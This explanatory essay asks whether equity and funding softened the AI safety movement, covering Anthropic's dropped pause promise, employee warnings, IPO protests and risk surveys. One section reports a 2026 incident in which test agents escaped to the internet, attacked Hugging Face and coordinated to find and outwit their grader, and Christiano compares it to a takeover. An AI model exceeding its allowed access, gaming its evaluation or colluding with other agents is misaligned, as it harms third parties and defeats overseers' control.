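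Public funding would free evaluators from depending on donors and companies. Governments could fund evaluations from taxes, or charge AI companies a fee and assign an evaluator to each, so that no company chose its own. Evaluators would then depend on politicians, who may want a national AI industry to succeed or may be quarrelling with a particular company. They would also still need access to the companies. Governments, unlike foundations, can compel this by law, so public funding would probably achieve most if it came with a legal right to inspect.

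Anthropic already uses one of the narrower remedies, a ban on stock ownership by members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The ban is easy to maintain because the company can recruit trustees who do not need the money. Critics doubt that the trust has enough power for its independence to matter. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

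The trustees also have interests other than stock. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* lists three who were serving when it was published: the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported. None of them could profit from Anthropic's shares, but organisations they lead or used to work for might receive donations from its staff. Anthropic could extend the ban to cover such gifts, but the charities would then lose money they could have spent on the poor, and their leaders might reasonably decline to become trustees.

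## Whether AI safety positions softened as the money arrived

If money made the AI safety movement more accommodating, its members should give lower estimates of the risk, ask for milder rules and get along better with AI companies than they did when the movement had little money. By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise, but prominent members of the movement, including some AI company employees, were describing the danger in stark terms, and others were protesting outside Anthropic's offices.

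### Early support for Anthropic

When Anthropic started in 2021, well-known figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, and rich sympathisers invested. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, recommended jobs there. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, criticises the 80,000 Hours job board for still advertising jobs that help AI companies grow commercially, such as prompt engineer and IT support. 80,000 Hours describes these jobs as hand-picked for tackling the world's most pressing problems. The post also claims that more than half of the board's audience know little about the possible harm of working at an AI company.

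The listings are reasonable evidence of accommodation, since few people would call IT support safety research, but they are weak evidence that shares caused it. Support for Anthropic began when its shares might still have become worthless, and 80,000 Hours gains no shares when a reader takes a job. Cooperation with AI companies is also older than Anthropic. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and argued that a careful group should get ahead so it would have time to make its models safe.

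Critics believe that Anthropic abandoned a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei thinking that the company would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the state of the art. Some employees replied that this restraint had been a strategy and never a commitment. Because the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic broke a promise or was misunderstood.

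Some effective altruists worry that safety positions can soften even when nobody holds shares. In their account, organisations that want influence in government hire people for their credentials and talk less about extinction to avoid putting these recruits off. The recruits change the culture, and the most worried staff leave. One effective altruist reports meeting graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed not to know that anyone feared human extinction.

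### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and dropped in 2026

Anthropic's written commitments are easier to compare than people's memories of conversations. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

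The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund describe how the exception grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

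Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made larger changes:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell short, with the exception above | No such promise |
| Protecting models from theft by foreign governments | A commitment for Anthropic at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
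| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | Work towards published goals, once a model can fit two years of progress into one |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular requirement | One every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May, according to its own list.

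Anthropic (2026) blames the change partly on ambiguous tests. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real materials take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. Anthropic adds that governments have moved slowly, and that no company can stop the most capable foreign intelligence services on its own. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also mentioned "heightened competition".

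The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. And ambiguous results make wishful thinking easier, as in the forecasting experiments. The new policy weakens the incentive, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it needs outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

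Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund also disliked the revised policy at first, but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Pausing would also have sent governments a much stronger warning than publishing an alarming report and carrying on.

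The revision is accommodation by the definition used here, because Anthropic gave up a commitment that could have set it against its investors and customers. The timing is consistent with a financial motive, since the revision came in the same month as a huge funding round. But Anthropic also says it needs to stay among the leading developers to do safety research, and the value of its shares depends on that same position. Its safety argument and its shareholders' interests therefore favored the same policy, and we can't tell from the text which mattered more.

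### The case for measures that do not slow a company down

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he stresses how much effort the existing protections took and thinks that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". If he is right, the most useful safety measures are those that a company can adopt without falling behind, because those are the ones it will adopt.

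Simple arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Let R be the risk of catastrophe from other companies' models, a the risk that Anthropic's models add, and s the fraction of the total that Anthropic's safety work removes. Continuing is safer than stopping if:

(R + a) × (1 − s) < R

Suppose R is 10% and a is one percentage point. Anthropic's safety work would then have to remove more than one-eleventh, or about 9%, of the 11% total risk. Removing 12% of it would lower the total to 9.7%, and the world would be slightly safer with Anthropic in the race. Removing 5% would leave the total at 10.45%, and Anthropic should stop. This calculation favours Anthropic because it assumes that competition from the company does not make its rivals hurry.

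Nobody can measure s. The people best placed to estimate it work at Anthropic, and many would lose a fortune if the answer were too low. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects the premise that companies are trapped. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters the companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

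Anthropic defends itself by arguing that competing on safety raises standards everywhere. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had wanted to create a "race to the top" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. A campaign group that built no models might have struggled to get AI companies to adopt these policies. But companies that copy Anthropic's commitments can also copy its retreat from them, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their own promises to pause without offering more transparency in return.

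Binding laws are a good test of Anthropic's motives, because a rule that applied to every company would not put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic implies it should push harder for such laws. Critics within effective altruism go further and accuse it of lobbying to weaken bills in California and New York and rules in Europe. They say it opposed compulsory safety plans, a new independent regulator and penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Anthropic now cites the New York law, the RAISE Act, as an example of its policy's influence. A company can support a bill's aim and oppose some of its clauses, so judging Anthropic's record would mean comparing each amendment it sought with its stated reasons.

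Anthropic's public demands then became stronger. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to develop AI more slowly. On the day of the listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That sounds much like the promise Anthropic dropped in February, although the speech included no thresholds that an outsider could check.

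### Warnings from people at the companies

Employees of AI companies also spoke more openly in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleagues were not surprised. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a *New York Times* report published in The Straits Times and based on conversations with a dozen employees of several companies, quotes an internal message from one of them: "Jacob took the group chat public." Another employee wrote that everyone had been saying the same thing in private. At least some staff therefore still had these fears but had not voiced them publicly.

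Others now did so under their own names. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would "kill us all", and Julie Steele of OpenAI asked companies to slow down. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also stressed that present models pose little risk, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. That view is compatible with working at Anthropic and believing that the company's future models might be lethal.

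The non-profit Palisade Research then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

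These interviews show that some well-paid people say the risks are high, but not how common such people are. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented among them. It had recorded 22 interviews but at first released only 12. Only one of those 12 people had worked for Anthropic, and he had left. Zvi attributes the shortage of current staff in such projects mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, a count of public statements will make Anthropic's staff seem less worried than they are.

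Paul Christiano fits the theory especially poorly. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later ran AI safety work for the US government. On 9 September 2026 he joined both the board of the foundation that owns part of OpenAI and the committee that oversees safety at the company. Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own aims and no government could stop them.

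His wording became stronger, but it is less clear how much his beliefs changed. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Many people would call 15% a high risk. In Toronto he said that any figure was a subjective opinion, but that the odds would be like a coin toss if companies built AI as fast as they could. He expected them to go more slowly, but still thought the risk was exceptionally high.

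He did report one change of mind. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI would speed up its own development in a sustained way from a half to about two-thirds. If the danger rose in proportion, an estimate of 15% would become 20%. He attributed his alarm to evidence, including AI's mathematics results in October and a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems now completed about 40% of those jobs acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier.

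Christiano also asked for a lot. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises his demand as a pause in research on better methods for the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. Zvi also thinks that, apart from the dates, Christiano could have described much the same danger in 2016. That would mean his view of the problem stayed largely the same through ten years of rising status. One person's consistency cannot show what happened to everyone else. 80,000 Hours, which critics accuse of supplying AI companies with staff through its job board, published his lectures as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

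### The break before the listing

Many in the AI safety movement once considered Anthropic an ally, but by November 2026 some of the movement's most prominent members treated the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

On 19 November, while Anthropic's founders celebrated at the Nasdaq, two groups gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. The first demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Its speakers included former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Coxon and Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that the second group, Stop AI, blocked the entrance at noon and that police arrested four people.

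UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing *The Guardian*, reports about three dozen protesters at 11 a.m., while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports more than 100 for the day. About 30 more protested in New York, where some had other complaints, such as AI's environmental impact and its use by immigration police.

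Who the hundred protesters were matters more than their number, which was small next to Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Kokotajlo and Coxon had both held well-paid jobs at AI companies. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked on training more capable models, not on safety, and that he promised to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations after being ridiculed for keeping them. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, doubted that the protest would sway Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thought had become far too trusting of the company.

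*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition that about 1,400 company employees eventually signed, asks for much less than the protesters did. It requests American support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi welcomes the text but notes that it never fully spells out the danger of extinction, which allowed people with quite different beliefs to sign.

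The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Amodei and four of his co-founders signed the petition, so the signers include people with some of the largest holdings in the industry. But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so signing created little tension between employees and their employers. Some signers wanted more than the petition asked for. According to Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required coordination to slow it down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

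Company staff and protesters therefore disagree less about the danger than about what to do and whom to blame. Hubinger and Coxon both think AI might kill everyone within about a decade, but Hubinger works at Anthropic, while Coxon wants the company to refuse to automate its research. A stake in one company could produce this pattern, because it gives staff more reason to avoid demands that would hurt their employer than to deny a danger that every company shares. But people who believe that careful companies are the best hope would behave the same way even without shares.

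### Dissent rose while the shares did

Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. Over the same months, protest and resignations became more common, and Amodei's calls for restraint grew stronger. This is the opposite of what one would expect if growing wealth steadily made the movement more accommodating.

This counts against the simple theory that more money always means less dissent, but a more careful version is still plausible. Wealth may have softened people's positions years ago and had little further effect after the first few million dollars. It may also have kept thousands of employees quiet while a small number left and spoke out loudly. The size of the stake mattered little in the Israeli experiment, so there is little reason to assume that opinions track the share price month by month.

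The listing may itself have encouraged protest, because it gave campaigners a date, a place and a crowd of journalists. It also gave them an argument, because a public company has to answer to investors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said the listing could increase the pressure on Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals. Money can therefore increase tension between a movement's wealthy members and the rest, even if it softens the wealthy members' positions.

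### The break-in at Hugging Face as a rival cause

A more direct explanation is a frightening event in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on a set of hacking problems, with some of their usual refusals weakened. The models found an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, reached a machine with internet access and attacked the platform Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, investigators later established that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was graded and to outwit it.

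Researchers had predicted for years that AI systems would pursue a goal by means their developers had forbidden. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control.

Nine of the employees interviewed for the *New York Times* report said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do. Coxon said such incidents had increased his fears. But he described his decision as gradual and emotional, and said it "eventually kind of snapped", so the break-in may have been the last of many reasons.

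Dissent had also started before July. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic, and Michaël Trazzi, a former safety researcher, joined him with one outside Google DeepMind's London office (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he also found it hard to ensure that values guided actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT, a concern unrelated to catastrophic risk. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June and later backed Coxon's warning.

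The break-in probably explains why dissent grew so quickly after July better than why it existed. It reached people with and without shares at the same time, so their reactions can be compared. If employees with large holdings reacted less than colleagues who had small holdings but the same views in June, their shares would be a plausible reason.

### Leavers, staff and a possible schism

Most of the loudest critics were outsiders or had already left. That could be a selection effect, in which the most worried people resign and calmer ones stay. Robert O'Callahan, for example, worked on faster chips for AI at Google and resigned because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. His departure made Google's workforce very slightly less worried on average, even though nobody's views had changed. Alternatively, the people who stay could be just as worried but careful about what they say,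 as the internal messages at Anthropic suggest.

The protests partly resemble the strict breakaway groups in Stark and Bainbridge's cycle. Some campaigners demand a ban, while many company staff prefer agreements that would let their employers continue at a slower pace. But in their theory, the better-off stay with the milder group, whereas Coxon and Kokotajlo both left. The side that stayed has not given up the old doctrine either, as Anthropic's prospectus shows.

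The explanations predict different answers from three kinds of people:

| Main cause of the pattern in 2026 | Employees with large holdings | People who resigned | Researchers who never had shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in changed minds | More worried after July | More worried after July | More worried after July |
| Staff are keeping quiet | As worried in anonymous answers as leavers, calmer in public | Same beliefs before and after leaving, but more outspoken | No gap between anonymous and public answers |
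| The worried leave | Calm from the day they joined | Worried well before they left | No particular change |
| Shares soften beliefs | Calmer as their holdings grew, even in anonymous answers | Less softened the smaller their holdings | No softening over the same period |

More than one row can be true at once. In a real schism, strict groups would also make rules against working for AI companies or taking their employees' money, and people would stop moving between the two sides, but neither has clearly happened.

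### What surveys can and cannot compare

The largest surveys ask AI researchers in general, most of whom do not belong to the safety movement. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Of these respondents, 1,321 answered one version of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

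AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. This time 1,489 people answered the question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, and only about a tenth of those contacted took part. Stated risk had apparently risen, but low response rates make a small change hard to interpret. For any survey:

true mean = r × (mean of those who reply) + (1 − r) × (mean of those who don't)

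With a 10% response rate and a mean of 18% among respondents, the mean for everyone surveyed would be 10.8% if non-respondents averaged 10%, and 19.8% if they averaged 20%. Both surveys were also too early to show any effect of the break-in or the listing.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly reworded version of the same question, and their average was 50.5%. An organisation that hired from that audience would look far more alarmed than one that hired from AI conferences, even if neither changed anyone's mind.

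A newer poll by the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and about 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about nine points.

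Only one study directly compares company staff with outsiders. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 experts. Those at the leading companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and their superiors encouraged these discussions, while academics were sceptical of the idea. If working for an AI company taught people to dismiss the danger, one would expect the opposite. But people can take rapid progress seriously without fearing it, and the prospect of rapid progress can help a company's share price. Company staff also see unreleased models, which may give them better reasons for their views.

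The interviewees generally doubted that fixed limits on AI development would work and preferred transparency rules. Companies find such rules easier to accept than a ban, but this preference does not prove accommodation, especially without a record of what the same people wanted ten years earlier.

None of these surveys compares people who own shares with people who don't, so none can show whether equity changes opinions about risk. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, is collecting anonymous answers from staff at six AI companies, but it does not plan to compare the companies. A useful survey would record how many shares each respondent holds, how many have vested and when they last sold any. Researchers would also need to interview the same people again after they sell or resign, and compare their answers with something they said about the risk before they joined.
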